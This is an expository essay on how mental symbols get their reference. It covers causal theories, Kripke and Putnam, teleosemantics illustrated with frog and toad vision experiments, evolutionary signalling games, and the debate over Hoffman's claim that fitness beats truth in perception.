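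Fodor's conditions seem to imply that the symbol refers to the pattern, not to horses. If horses came to look different, they would stop triggering the symbol, but the old pattern would still trigger it. If the pattern stopped triggering the symbol, horses would too. The horses' effect on the symbol therefore depends on the pattern's. Fodor replies that there is no single pattern. A glimpse of a mane, a whinny or a smell of the stable can make someone think of a horse, and with suitable background beliefs almost anything could. If the symbol did not mean *horse*, it would have to mean an endless list of possible stimuli, and Fodor denies that a basic symbol can mean that. Cummins describes a similar argument in Dretske's later work, that when a creature keeps learning new signs of a thing, only the thing stays the same.

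This is persuasive about a whole lifetime, but it is hard to reconcile with Fodor's requirement that the dependence hold at a single moment. At any moment, a person has a particular set of beliefs, and only a limited range of stimuli would trigger "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty. If many looks and sounds can trigger the symbol, each can do so without the others, and all would still do so if horses changed. Then no link is one that all the others depend on, and the theory gives the symbol no content.

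The walker's figures show how hard it is to solve the disjunction and distance problems together. Two obvious ways to compare candidates are by how likely each is to be present when the symbol occurs, as Dretske did, and by how likely the symbol is to occur when each is present.

| Candidate referent | Probability of the candidate, given "horse" | Probability of "horse", given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
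| Horse | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Cow | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Horse or cow | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Pattern on the retina | 1.00 | 0.90 |

*Horse* doesn't rank first in either column. In the first, it might rank above any single pattern if the patterns were more varied, but it can never rank above *horse or cow*. In the second, it already ranks above *horse or cow*, because cows bring the average down. But it can't rank above the pattern as long as horses trigger the symbol only by producing that pattern, since some horses fail to produce it. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causal relations, along with 240 combinations of them. Some can solve the disjunction problem and some the distance problem, but none can solve both. They still think it would be premature to give up on purely probabilistic theories, and they see some promise in one of the three responses they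 consider.

Robert Rupert's best test theory of 1999 supplements probabilities with a restriction to natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone has a word for them. A symbol for a natural kind refers to whichever kind triggers it most efficiently, as in the table's last column. Neither *horse or cow* nor a pattern on the retina looks like a natural kind, so the symbol refers to horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an awkward case, a child who has seldom met a pig but has often heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" The question may trigger "pig" more reliably than pigs do, and questions could count as a natural kind in linguistics, so the theory could imply that the child's "pig" refers to the question. Rupert's restriction still handles many cases, but it assumes that the world comes divided into kinds, which is a claim about what exists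 and not about causes.

### Names and chains of speakers

The horse in the field can affect the person who thinks about it, but nobody alive has met Bucephalus, the horse of Alexander the Great, and people still refer to him easily. Many philosophers once held that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions people associate with it. Saul Kripke attacked this view in 1970 in lectures later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof from an unknown man named Schmidt. On the description view, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they used the name "Gödel". It seems much more natural to say that they would be talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

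In Kripke's alternative, somebody names a thing, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A later speaker refers to the original bearer because a chain of speakers leads back to it. Someone who thinks that Bucephalus was a Roman general therefore still refers to a horse, and has a false belief about it. This is an attractive account of error because the speaker's beliefs don't fix the referent.

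Besides a causal chain, Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. Otherwise, someone who borrowed "Bucephalus" for a pet hamster would still be referring to Alexander's horse. Even this intention may not be enough. Gareth Evans pointed out in 1973 that "Madagascar" had once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding, although the people who made the mistake presumably meant to follow local usage. The intention to use a name as others do is also already about something. Kripke's chains therefore explain how reference passes between speakers, much as Harnad's definitions pass it between words, but not how thoughts come to refer in the first place.

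The causal chain behind a name can also begin without a referent. Nineteenth-century astronomers gave the name "Vulcan" to a planet they believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury, but no such planet exists. People can still understand the claim that Vulcan is hot, so that thought can't get its content from a causal link with Vulcan.

### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of stuff in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H2O but a different compound, abbreviated XYZ, that looks and tastes exactly like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and feelings, as far as either could tell. Putnam argued that "water" still referred to H2O when the first person used it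 and to XYZ when the second did. A visitor from Earth who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, even if nobody could have found out.

If Putnam is right, a symbol's reference depends partly on facts outside its user's head, a view called semantic externalism. Those facts include what other people know. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because his community included experts who could.

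Unlike some other causal theorists, Putnam bases his argument on the samples that people have actually dealt with. According to Fodor, Dretske holds that on a planet with both H2O and XYZ, someone who learned "water" only from XYZ would mean *H2O or XYZ*, because H2O would have triggered the symbol too. An account based on actual samples can say that the person means XYZ. Such an account also implies, contrary to Harnad, that "gold" would have referred to fool's gold if all the samples had been fool's gold.

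### The qua problem

Naming something from a sample is also difficult because a sample is many things at once. Suppose someone points at a glass of water and calls the stuff in it "water". The stuff is H2O, but it is also a liquid, a drink and something that could put out a fire. The speaker has causal contact with all of these, so causal contact alone doesn't determine which one the word names. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to name the sample as one of these things.

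Further samples rule out some of the candidates. Seawater is not good to drink, and milk is a liquid that people don't call "water". But other candidates occur together in every sample. Wherever there is a cow, there is also a brief stage in a cow's life and a collection of attached cow parts. These examples go back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that none of the existing naturalistic accounts can settle whether a symbol refers to cows or to these alternatives.

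The obvious reply is that the speaker was thinking of the sample as a kind of liquid. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny accept something like this in *Language and Reality* (1987), combining causal contact with a description in the speaker's mind. This may well be right about public words, but a description uses other symbols, so it helps explain reference only if those symbols already refer.

In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Pesonen would give up the search for a determinate referent and judge mental representations by how well they serve their users' purposes. That seems premature, because causal history works very well for choosing between separate things that look alike, such as Judy and Trudy or H2O and XYZ. It works badly when the candidates are present together, as the horse and its image are, or when they are the same stuff classified in different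 ways. For example, a thirsty person and a firefighter may have the same causal contact with a bucket of water, but one needs a drink and the other needs something to put out a fire.

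## The frog and the fly: reference through natural selection

Teleosemantics explains what symbols refer to by how they helped earlier creatures survive. For example, a thirsty person is interested in a bucket of water because human bodies evolved to need water. Much of the argument concerns a simpler case, a frog that catches flies.

### What frogs and toads respond to

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve. They placed a frog in front of a hollow aluminium hemisphere and slid small objects across its inner surface with a magnet on the other side. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to try things a frog might eat or run away from.

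They found four main kinds of fibre. Three respond respectively to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming. The fourth kind, which they named convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline. A dark square slightly wider than such a fibre's field of view had no effect when it entered side first, but a strong effect when it entered corner first. In another test, the fibre did not fire when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

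The team admitted they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The two names anticipate a long philosophical dispute, because "convexity detector" describes what makes the fibre fire, and "bug perceiver" describes what the firing is useful for. In a pond, whatever makes the fibre fire is usually a bug. But a frog will starve to death among insects that don't move, and it will leap at almost any small moving object.

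Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarises similar work on toads that began in the 1960s. The basic method was to move black shapes around a toad and count how often it turned towards them. In one version, described in *Correlation Analysis of Prey Feature Detectors in Toads*, Ewert et al. (1978) started with a small square and lengthened it in steps, either along its direction of movement or across it. Within limits, toads treat a shape that is long in the direction of movement as prey, and one that is long across it as inedible or threatening, so a horizontal stripe looks like a worm to a toad when it moves sideways, but not when it moves up or down.

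Some neurons in the toad's optic tectum, a part of the midbrain, share this preference, but cells earlier in the visual pathway, in the retina, don't. When a wormlike stripe approached a freely moving toad, such a neuron fired faster and faster, and the toad turned towards the stripe just after its firing peaked. When the stripe was upright, the neuron fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these neurons makes a toad hunt with no prey in sight. When Ewert destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits them, both the neurons and the toads stopped distinguishing between the two shapes. Toads have the preference as soon as they leave the tadpole stage, before they have caught anything, so it must come from evolution rather than the individual toad's experience.

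### Why snapping at a pellet is a mistake

Suppose someone flicks a small dark pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. Under the simplest causal theory, the snap can't be a mistake, just as thinking "horse" at the sight of a cow can't be. To call the snap a mistake, we need a standard that the frog can fail to meet.

Biological functions supply one. On the account most teleosemanticists accept, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and pass on the genes for hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such functions allow for malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

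The frog's signal has a similar history. When it occurred in ancestral frogs, they shot out their tongues and often enough caught an insect. Frogs have the signal today because of those meals. The pellet triggers the same signal and movement but provides no meal. The signal is therefore false, although every part of the frog is working normally.

This doesn't require the signal to have been right most of the time. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still what sperm are for. A frog's signal could likewise mean food even if nine snaps in ten had always missed, as long as the successful snaps explain why frogs still have the signal. Dretske's probability condition, by contrast, required a learning period without errors.

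### Food, or something small and dark?

The verdict on the pellet assumed that the signal is about food. Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first full versions of teleosemantics in 1984, reaches that conclusion by looking at how an animal uses a signal. Papineau explains the idea in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up at another, and look down at a third. These responses help them avoid leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls mean that a leopard, an eagle or a snake is near. Millikan calls the monkey that gives the alarm the producer and the monkey that reacts to it the consumer.

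Inside a frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that controls the tongue. To find the signal's content, Millikan first identifies the consumer's function, which is to get food into the frog. She then asks what had to be true when the signal occurred for the mechanism to do this in the usual way in ancestral frogs. There had to be food at that place and time, so the signal means something like "frog food here now". This also deals with the distance problem, because the food nourished those frogs and the light and retinal images did not.

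But ancestral frogs also needed other things, such as oxygen and gravity. Millikan's defenders exclude these because they are present whether or not the signal occurs. The requirements that the fly carry no disease and that no crow be nearby are harder to exclude. Millikan replies that the signal could mean *uninfected fly with no crow about* only if the frog's eyes received some evidence of infections and crows, which they do not. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the signal's content depend partly on what the signal's producer can respond to.

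Karen Neander's theory is based on that dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander holds that a sensory signal represents whatever natural selection favoured the system for responding to. A response requires a cause. An insect's food value has no effect on a frog's eye, but its being small, dark and moving does, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving. The light that reaches the eye is also a cause, but Neander excludes it because responding to the light was a means of responding to the object. Ewert's recordings offer some support for this, since neurons in the tectum of a freely moving toad respond to an object's actual size, while cells in the retina respond to the size of its image.

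For Neander, the frog that snaps at the pellet hasn't misrepresented anything. The pellet is small, dark and moving, as the signal indicates, and the frog is just unlucky that it isn't food. Misrepresentation occurs when the wrong kind of object triggers the signal, as happens in frogs with certain brain injuries, which try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. These frogs show that a theory can allow for error without counting the pellet as one, which some philosophers had thought impossible.

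One of Ewert's results shows what each theory explains well. A toad hunting a black stripe on a white background snaps at the front end, where a worm's head would be. With a white stripe on a black background, it aims at the back end and usually misses. In both cases, it aims where the scene is getting darker. If the toad's signal means that something is getting darker there, it is accurate and explains where the tongue goes, whereas if it means that there is prey there, it is false, which explains why the toad goes hungry.

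*How Frogs See the World* proposes choosing between theories by checking whether the contents they assign fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and concludes that Millikan's theory fails. That seems right if we want to explain how vision works. Vision researchers usually assume that an animal represents how a thing looks before it represents anything hidden, such as food value, whereas Millikan's frog represents food without first representing the thing's appearance. But we can't explain why frogs have this signal at all without mentioning food.

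### Can selection choose between flies and black specks?

Fodor once hoped for help from biology, but he came to think that natural selection couldn't settle such questions. In *Against Darwinism*, he considers a wood in which all the flies are "ambient black nuisances" and all the ambient black nuisances are flies. A frog that catches one catches the other, so the same frogs eat and the same frogs starve whichever description we use. Fodor concludes that selection can't make the frog's signal mean *fly* instead of *ambient black nuisance*.

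One possible reply uses the example of the heart. Every heart that pumps also makes a thumping sound, so evolution has preserved both. But hearts are for pumping, because pumping kept animals alive and thumping did not. Two properties can always occur together and still have different effects. *Darwin and Disjunction* adds that a state counts as the solution to a survival problem only under certain descriptions, and that the general laws of foraging theory depend on using those descriptions.

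This reply works less well for frogs than for hearts. A fly's blackness never nourished a frog, but it helped trigger the signal that the frog needed to get its meal. Colour and food value therefore both help explain why frogs have the signal. Neander illustrates the same difficulty with a population of antelopes. A new form of haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen, which let them graze on higher ground, where the richer pasture made them healthier and more likely to breed. Each of these effects helped the new form spread, so each has some claim to be its function. The problem would remain even in a wood where many black specks were not flies.

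Other philosophers have proposed further contents for the frog's signal. Nicholas Agar includes every property that played a part in natural selection, and Manolo Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why those properties occur together. The table shows what each proposal implies when a frog snaps at a pellet, at a small dark beetle that it can digest, or, after a brain injury, at a hand.

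| Proposal | What the signal means | Pellet | Beetle | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Mistake | Correct | Mistake |
| Martínez | Something like "a fly" | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Each proposal gives a definite answer, so Fodor was wrong if he meant that teleosemantics cannot give one. But the answers differ, and nothing in the frog's evolutionary history determines which is right. Bergman thinks that if the signal's content really is indeterminate, that would explain why the dispute has lasted so long, and argues that human beliefs need not be indeterminate too. Accepting indeterminacy seems the most sensible position on frogs, because all the candidate contents concern the same object in front of the animal, and in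 its normal surroundings one rarely applies without the others.

### The kimu and the snorf

Paul Pietroski invented a creature for which Millikan's choice is much harder to accept. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. By luck, this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf.

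On Millikan's theory, no kimu represents red, and the brain state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu may never have met a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will walk towards it. Pietroski concludes that the kimu are looking for something red and have no thoughts about snorf.

Millikan accepts the consequence. She compares the kimu to a tortoise that represents food in a certain direction, although food value is invisible and can't have caused what the tortoise sees. Carolyn Price, who defends a similar theory, adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. But it doesn't seem to be the kimu's reason, because it can't explain why they walk towards the flag. Neander's theory avoids the problem, since the brain state responds to red and not to the absence of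 snorf. In this case, at least, looking at what causes the brain state gives the more believable answer.

### Reaching quarks

Natural selection might account for a signal about food, but it can't have shaped a concept of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor could have gained an advantage by noticing where they were.

Millikan's answer relies on derived functions. An octopus changes the pattern on its skin to match its surroundings. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that makes the patterns, and each new pattern gets its function from that mechanism. If the octopus settles on a tiled floor, the resulting pattern has the function of hiding it there, even if no octopus has ever seen a tile before. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* points out that a mechanism working in abnormal conditions may produce something that can't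 perform its function.

Millikan thinks that concepts can get their functions in the same way. People may inherit a mechanism for learning to recognise faces. When it forms a concept of a new neighbour, that concept has the function of recognising that neighbour, even though the neighbour played no part in the mechanism's evolution.

Learning can also act as a kind of selection. In Dretske's later theory, rewards give a neural state control over some behaviour because the state indicates something useful, and the state comes to represent that thing. Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske faces a dilemma. If the state must never occur without its referent during learning, the theory doesn't fit real animals, which make mistakes throughout learning. If a looser connection is enough, a bird's neural state may indicate a housefly, a fly, prey and a small dark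 moving speck, all to different degrees. Rewards accompany each of these to some extent, so, as with the frog, they don't determine which one the state represents.

Buckner would instead look at where learning is heading to decide what a concept refers to. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects feathers and quacking, and when these don't appear, they start relying on better signs of ducks. On this proposal, the concept refers to ducks because correcting such errors would tend to make it track ducks more closely. Misrepresentation is then something the thinker can detect.

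"Quark" is still a harder case than "duck" or a neighbour's face. The neighbour was there when the concept formed, while physicists inferred that quarks exist from a theory they could state only with many other concepts. Papineau allows for this dependence because he thinks that people can recombine basic concepts, once they have content, into thoughts that never helped anyone survive. Selection and learning might then account for the first concepts, and composition, as in Harnad's zebra example, for many of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that no naturalistic theory yet clearly explains how people think about quarks, and it treats such concepts as the most serious objection to teleosemantics.

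### Does the distant past matter?

Godfrey-Smith attributes much of the controversy over these theories to another consequence, that an organism's history affects what its present thoughts are about. It seems odd that a person's thought about lunch should depend on what happened to their ancestors millions of years ago. These theories also imply that Swampman, the philosophers' name for an exact copy of a person assembled by chance a moment ago, would have no thoughts about anything.

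Part of the oddity disappears if only recent history counts. The ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but flippers are not for flying. Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore tie a trait's function to the selection that has recently maintained it. This selection continues as long as harmful mutations keep appearing and dying out, so a frog's signal can get its content from selection in fairly recent generations. For many human concepts, the relevant selection would be learning within a single life.

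Bence Nanay removes history from the account of functions. Roughly, he holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would help the organism to survive and reproduce. On this account Swampman has thoughts, but content depends on what would happen in imagined circumstances, and critics doubt that the account captures functions. Keeping some history seems acceptable, since biologists readily use the category of offspring, which also depends on facts about the past. The historical theory also doesn't require anyone to know a trait's history before using the concept of function. Ewert could find out how toads recognise prey without knowing what their ancestors ate.

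### Selection without the details

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied to Searle with a much shorter version of the selection account. He suggested that people, like the computers Searle criticised, are purely syntactic beings, which process symbols only according to their form. In his account, human symbols still correspond to things in the world because creatures with badly grounded symbols died out far more often than those with well-grounded ones. He and two colleagues mention the idea in a paper, where they call it one of very many possible explanations.

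This answers Searle's challenge by denying that human brains need any special power that computers lack. Like teleosemantics, it attributes the difference between them to the history of their symbols. But Millikan uses selection to say what it is for a symbol to be about food, whereas Armstrong uses it to explain why creatures with well-grounded symbols are common. His explanation assumes that some symbols are well grounded and others are not, without saying what makes them so. It also can't settle whether the frog's symbol means *fly* or *small dark speck*, because frogs would survive equally often with either content. One critic objected that survival shows only that a creature's predictions are accurate.

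Abram Demski's later essay *Teleosemantics!* comes closer to a definition by proposing that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a territory and not the other way round, although each carries the same amount of information about the other. The mapmaker changes only the map to make the two match. The optimising process can be a person choosing words, but then the meaning of that person's thoughts also needs explaining. It can also be learning or evolution, which require no thinker at the start.

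Demski's definition fits maps better than frogs, because a mapmaker usually wants the map to be accurate, while natural selection favored frogs that caught food. If a wasted snap does little harm and a missed fly means a lost meal, a frog that snaps at every small moving thing may do better than one that snaps only at flies.

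## Simulated populations: does selection favour true symbols?

Teleosemanticists usually start from a signal that already works, such as the frog's, and ask what it means. A more abstract model can show how a meaningless signal might acquire meaning. The philosopher David Lewis described the model in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later combined it with natural selection.

### Lewis's signalling game

The game has a sender and a receiver, such as two vervet monkeys, which warn each other of predators. A leopard or an eagle appears, with equal probability. The sender sees which it is and makes one of two arbitrary sounds, A or B. The receiver hears the sound but can't see the predator, and either climbs a tree or looks up. Climbing is right for leopards and looking up for eagles. Both players get 1 if the receiver does the right thing and 0 otherwise.

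Each player has four possible rules. The table shows the average payoff for every combination.

| Sender's rule | A: climb, B: look up | A: look up, B: climb | Always climb | Always look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for leopard, B for eagle | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B for leopard, A for eagle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two combinations of rules succeed every time, one pairing A with leopards and the other pairing A with eagles. Neither is better, because swapping A and B in both players' rules leaves every payoff unchanged. This is why Lewis used the game as a model of purely conventional meaning. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that the players don't need a language of thought to reach either convention.

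### From near-chance to a convention

Skyrms replaces the two players with large populations of senders and receivers who meet at random and reproduce according to their payoffs. If p is the share of a population that follows some rule, u is that rule's average payoff and U is the average for the whole population, the share changes at the rate

dp/dt = p × (u − U)

This equation is called the replicator dynamics. Rules that do better than average spread, and the others decline.

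Suppose everyone follows one of the two rules that distinguish the predators, as in Skyrms's simplest case. At the start, 51 per cent of senders use A for leopards and 51 per cent of receivers climb when they hear A. These senders succeed 51 per cent of the time and the others 49 per cent. In a version of the model with separate generations, each rule's next share is its current share multiplied by its success rate and divided by the population's average success rate, which is 0.5002. The 51 per cent becomes 52, and the advantage then grows faster because, as the majority rule spreads in each population, the matching rule in the other succeeds more often.

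| Generation | Share following the first convention | Information that A carries about leopards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0.03 bits |
| 2 | 54% | 0.11 bits |
| 4 | 65% | 0.39 bits |
| 6 | 93% | 0.89 bits |
| 7 | 99.4% | 0.99 bits |

The last column shows how much hearing A changes the probability of a leopard, calculated as log2[P(leopard given A) / P(leopard)]. At the start this is log2(0.51/0.5), or almost zero. Once every sender follows the convention, it is log2(1/0.5), or one bit. If both populations had started at 49 per cent, they would have reached the opposite convention just as quickly.

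*Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) shows that almost every starting point still leads to one of the two conventions when all eight rules are allowed. In a population where everyone ignores the predators and the sounds, the average payoff is 0.5. A few newcomers who all follow one of the conventions also get 0.5 with the natives but 1 with one another, so they spread.

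Information alone doesn't amount to reference, even though this looks like grounding without an interpreter. If all the senders followed one convention and all the receivers the other, A would still carry a full bit about leopards, but every receiver would do the wrong thing. Even when the conventions match, A carries one bit about the predator and one bit about what the receiver will do, and nothing in the game determines whether it means "there is a leopard" or "climb".

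Error is also a problem. Suppose A's meaning excludes only states in which nobody ever sends it. In generation 7, a few senders still use A for eagles, so A doesn't exclude eagles and is never false. It might be better to define A's meaning by the convention the population is approaching, much as Buckner looks at where learning is heading. Under that definition, a sender who uses A for an eagle sends a false signal.

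### When signalling stalls

The examples so far have assumed that leopards and eagles are equally common. If nine predators in ten are leopards, receivers who always climb are right 90 per cent of the time, whatever they hear. Suppose that half the senders always say A and the other half always say B. A mutant receiver who responds differently to A and B will then be right only half the time, and will die out. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms calls this a pooling equilibrium, because the senders signal the same way whichever predator they see. A population is more likely to get stuck there when the probabilities are more unequal, but it also loses less by doing so.

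A little random mutation helps signalling evolve. If senders and receivers mutate at the same low rate, almost every population escapes from pooling as long as the more common state has a probability below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. Above that, some populations develop signals and others don't. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, signalling evolves whatever the probabilities. Signalling is also more likely to evolve if individuals tend to meet others of their own type, or if the rare state matters more, as when a rare predator is deadly.

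Populations can also get stuck when there are three equally likely states. If we add snakes, a third sound C and a third response, senders may come to use A for both leopards and eagles, and either B or C for snakes. Receivers who hear A sometimes climb and sometimes look up, so they succeed two-thirds of the time overall. Huttegger and colleagues found that about 4.7 per cent of random starting points lead to this partial pooling. In simulations with mutation rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, however, the populations always ended up close to a full convention.

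In the stalled population, A raises the probability of a leopard from one-third to one-half, which is 0.58 bits of information, while B raises the probability of a snake from one-third to 1, which is 1.58 bits. The natural reading of A is "leopard or eagle". This disjunctive content seems correct because nobody in the population uses A to tell the two predators apart, even though causal theorists tried hard to avoid contents like *horse or cow*.

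In 1996, Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". After describing these results, he wrote, "I was wrong." Signals often evolve from nothing, but they don't always distinguish everything worth distinguishing.

### Does fitness beat truth?

Lewis's game has one right act for each state, so players who want the full payoff have to distinguish the states. Armstrong's suggestion that creatures with badly grounded symbols died out requires something similar to be true outside the game. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks it usually isn't. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored far apart on the disk, and the user is better off not seeing where they are.

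Hoffman and his colleagues tested this idea with a resource game, in which animals compete for territories that contain different quantities of something they need. The animals can't perceive the exact quantity, only a few categories such as colours. A perceptual system counts as truthful, or veridical, if its categories keep the quantities in order, so that every quantity that looks green is greater than every quantity that looks red, or the reverse.

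Truthful perception does badly when the payoff rises and then falls as the perceived quantity increases. For example, a frog lays its eggs in salty pools, and few of the eggs hatch if the water is too fresh or too salty. The frog and the payoffs both come from Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, although the paper doesn't combine them in this way.

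| Salinity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Truthful frog sees | red | red | red | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green |
| Interface frog sees | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | red | red | red |

For the truthful frog, red pools are worth 11 on average and green pools 9.2, so colour is a poor guide to a pool's worth. Offered two pools at random, it gets 10.7 on average, barely more than the 10.2 it would get by choosing blindly. For the interface frog, green pools are worth 17.6 on average and red pools 4, and it gets 13.9. Moving the truthful frog's boundary to between 3 and 4 would raise its average to 12.0, the most it could get with any truthful division into two colours.

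Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, present a general theorem comparing two ways of choosing between perceptions. An animal using the Truth strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each perception, then chooses the perception whose most probable cause is worth most. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy considers every state that might have caused each perception, weights each state's value by its probability, and chooses the perception with the highest average.

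Their example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3, and two perceptions (here, smells). The first smell most probably comes from the food worth 4, and the second from the food worth 3, so Truth chooses the first. But the second smell has a one-in-five chance of coming from the food worth 20, compared with one in thirteen for the first. The first smell is therefore worth 5 on average and the second 6.6, so Fitness-only chooses the second.

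If an animal can have n different perceptions, the theorem states that Fitness-only will drive Truth to extinction in a large population with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), taken over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities. This lower bound is one-third for four perceptions, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for 101. The proof relies on the fact that no other way of choosing can give a higher average payoff than choosing the option with the highest average payoff. Prakash and colleagues then only need to estimate how often the two strategies prefer the same territory, which they do by treating the payoffs and prior probabilities as arbitrary and unrelated.

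That assumption is generous because it includes payoff functions that jump wildly between one quantity and the next, whereas in nature slightly saltier water is usually slightly better or worse. With smooth payoffs and fairly precise perception, the most probable state is worth about as much as the average, so the two strategies would often agree.

A more basic objection is that Truth loses because it ignores its own uncertainty, not because it perceives the world accurately. Both strategies use the same senses, and Fitness-only needs the probabilities of all three real foods to calculate its averages, so it seems to represent more of the world than Truth does. Prakash and colleagues reply, in effect, that they adopted this framework only to compare the strategies, and that they reject the idea that perception is inference about an objective world. But then the theorem gives little direct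 support to their own view of perception.

Hoffman also cites an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen answered that the beetle may be correctly representing a shiny brown surface, which is what Neander would say about the frog and the pellet. Hoffman replied, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), that perceptions do not truthfully represent either fitness or objective features of the world, and are just good enough to beat the competition. On this view, it is hard to say what the beetle gets wrong about the bottle.

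### Creatures with more than one goal

The interface frog sees red both when a pool is nearly fresh and when it is very salty. Suppose it also eats fly larvae, which live in fresh water. When it is hungry, it should avoid green pools, but it can't tell which red pools are fresh, and half of the salinities that look red to it are the highest ones. The truthful frog can go to any red pool without ending up in very salty water.

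In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez develops this kind of reply with a model based on bark beetles, which choose a tree by its smell and bark colour. He first reproduces Hoffman's result with one humped payoff function and four signals, where the best truthful strategy earns 0.48 and the best interface strategy 0.67. He then gives the beetle two payoff functions, one for each bark colour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best smell strength is 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones. The part of the beetle that classifies smells doesn't receive information about bark colour, but the part that makes the decision does.

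A smell system tuned to only one kind of tree now scores 0.40, and one tuned to both peaks scores 0.44. A system that just reports the smell's strength scores 0.66, because the beetle can choose the weakest smell among dark trees and the strongest among light ones. This truthful strategy scores highest whenever the two peaks are more than about one standard deviation apart.

Berke and colleagues let the perceptual systems evolve. Each simulation began with 1,000 individuals that sorted eleven quantities into two colours at random, so nearly all were untruthful. The individuals made 100 choices per generation for 1,500 generations, and always knew which payoff function applied. A truthful system became the most common in 8 per cent of simulations with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five and 97 per cent with 2,000. The variety of functions mattered more than their number, as two functions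 that hardly overlapped were enough to produce a truthful system every time.

Prakash and colleagues had already considered changing needs, and replied that the payoff function is the same for both strategies at any moment, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage. However, an animal that switches from laying eggs to feeding can recalculate the value of each perception only if it still has information about salinity. The interface frog can't tell whether a red pool is fresh or very salty.

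Berke and colleagues rely on one disputed assumption, that perception stays the same when goals change. They cite visual illusions that persist after people learn the truth, but concede that psychologists disagree about how far this generalises. If pools looked different to a frog when it was hungry, the frog could have a separate interface for each task. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, similarly argue that changes in the environment favour perception that is at least partly accurate.

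The word "truthful" is also too strong for what these simulations show. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82 per cent of individuals just divided the eleven quantities into a low group and a high group of nearly equal size. This preserved the order of one variable, which the modellers had chosen, so the simulations don't test whether a creature could discover which variables there are.

In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva gives a mathematical account that covers both sides' results. He assumes that a fixed perceptual system serves many tasks. He proves that, if enough perceptions are available, the best system separates two states of the world whenever some task requires different answers for them. States that no task distinguishes can share a perception without making the system perform worse. With a single task, the best system can therefore be one of Hoffman's interfaces. Adding tasks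 can increase the number of useful distinctions but never reduce it. Whether a population reaches the best system depends on which mutations can occur.

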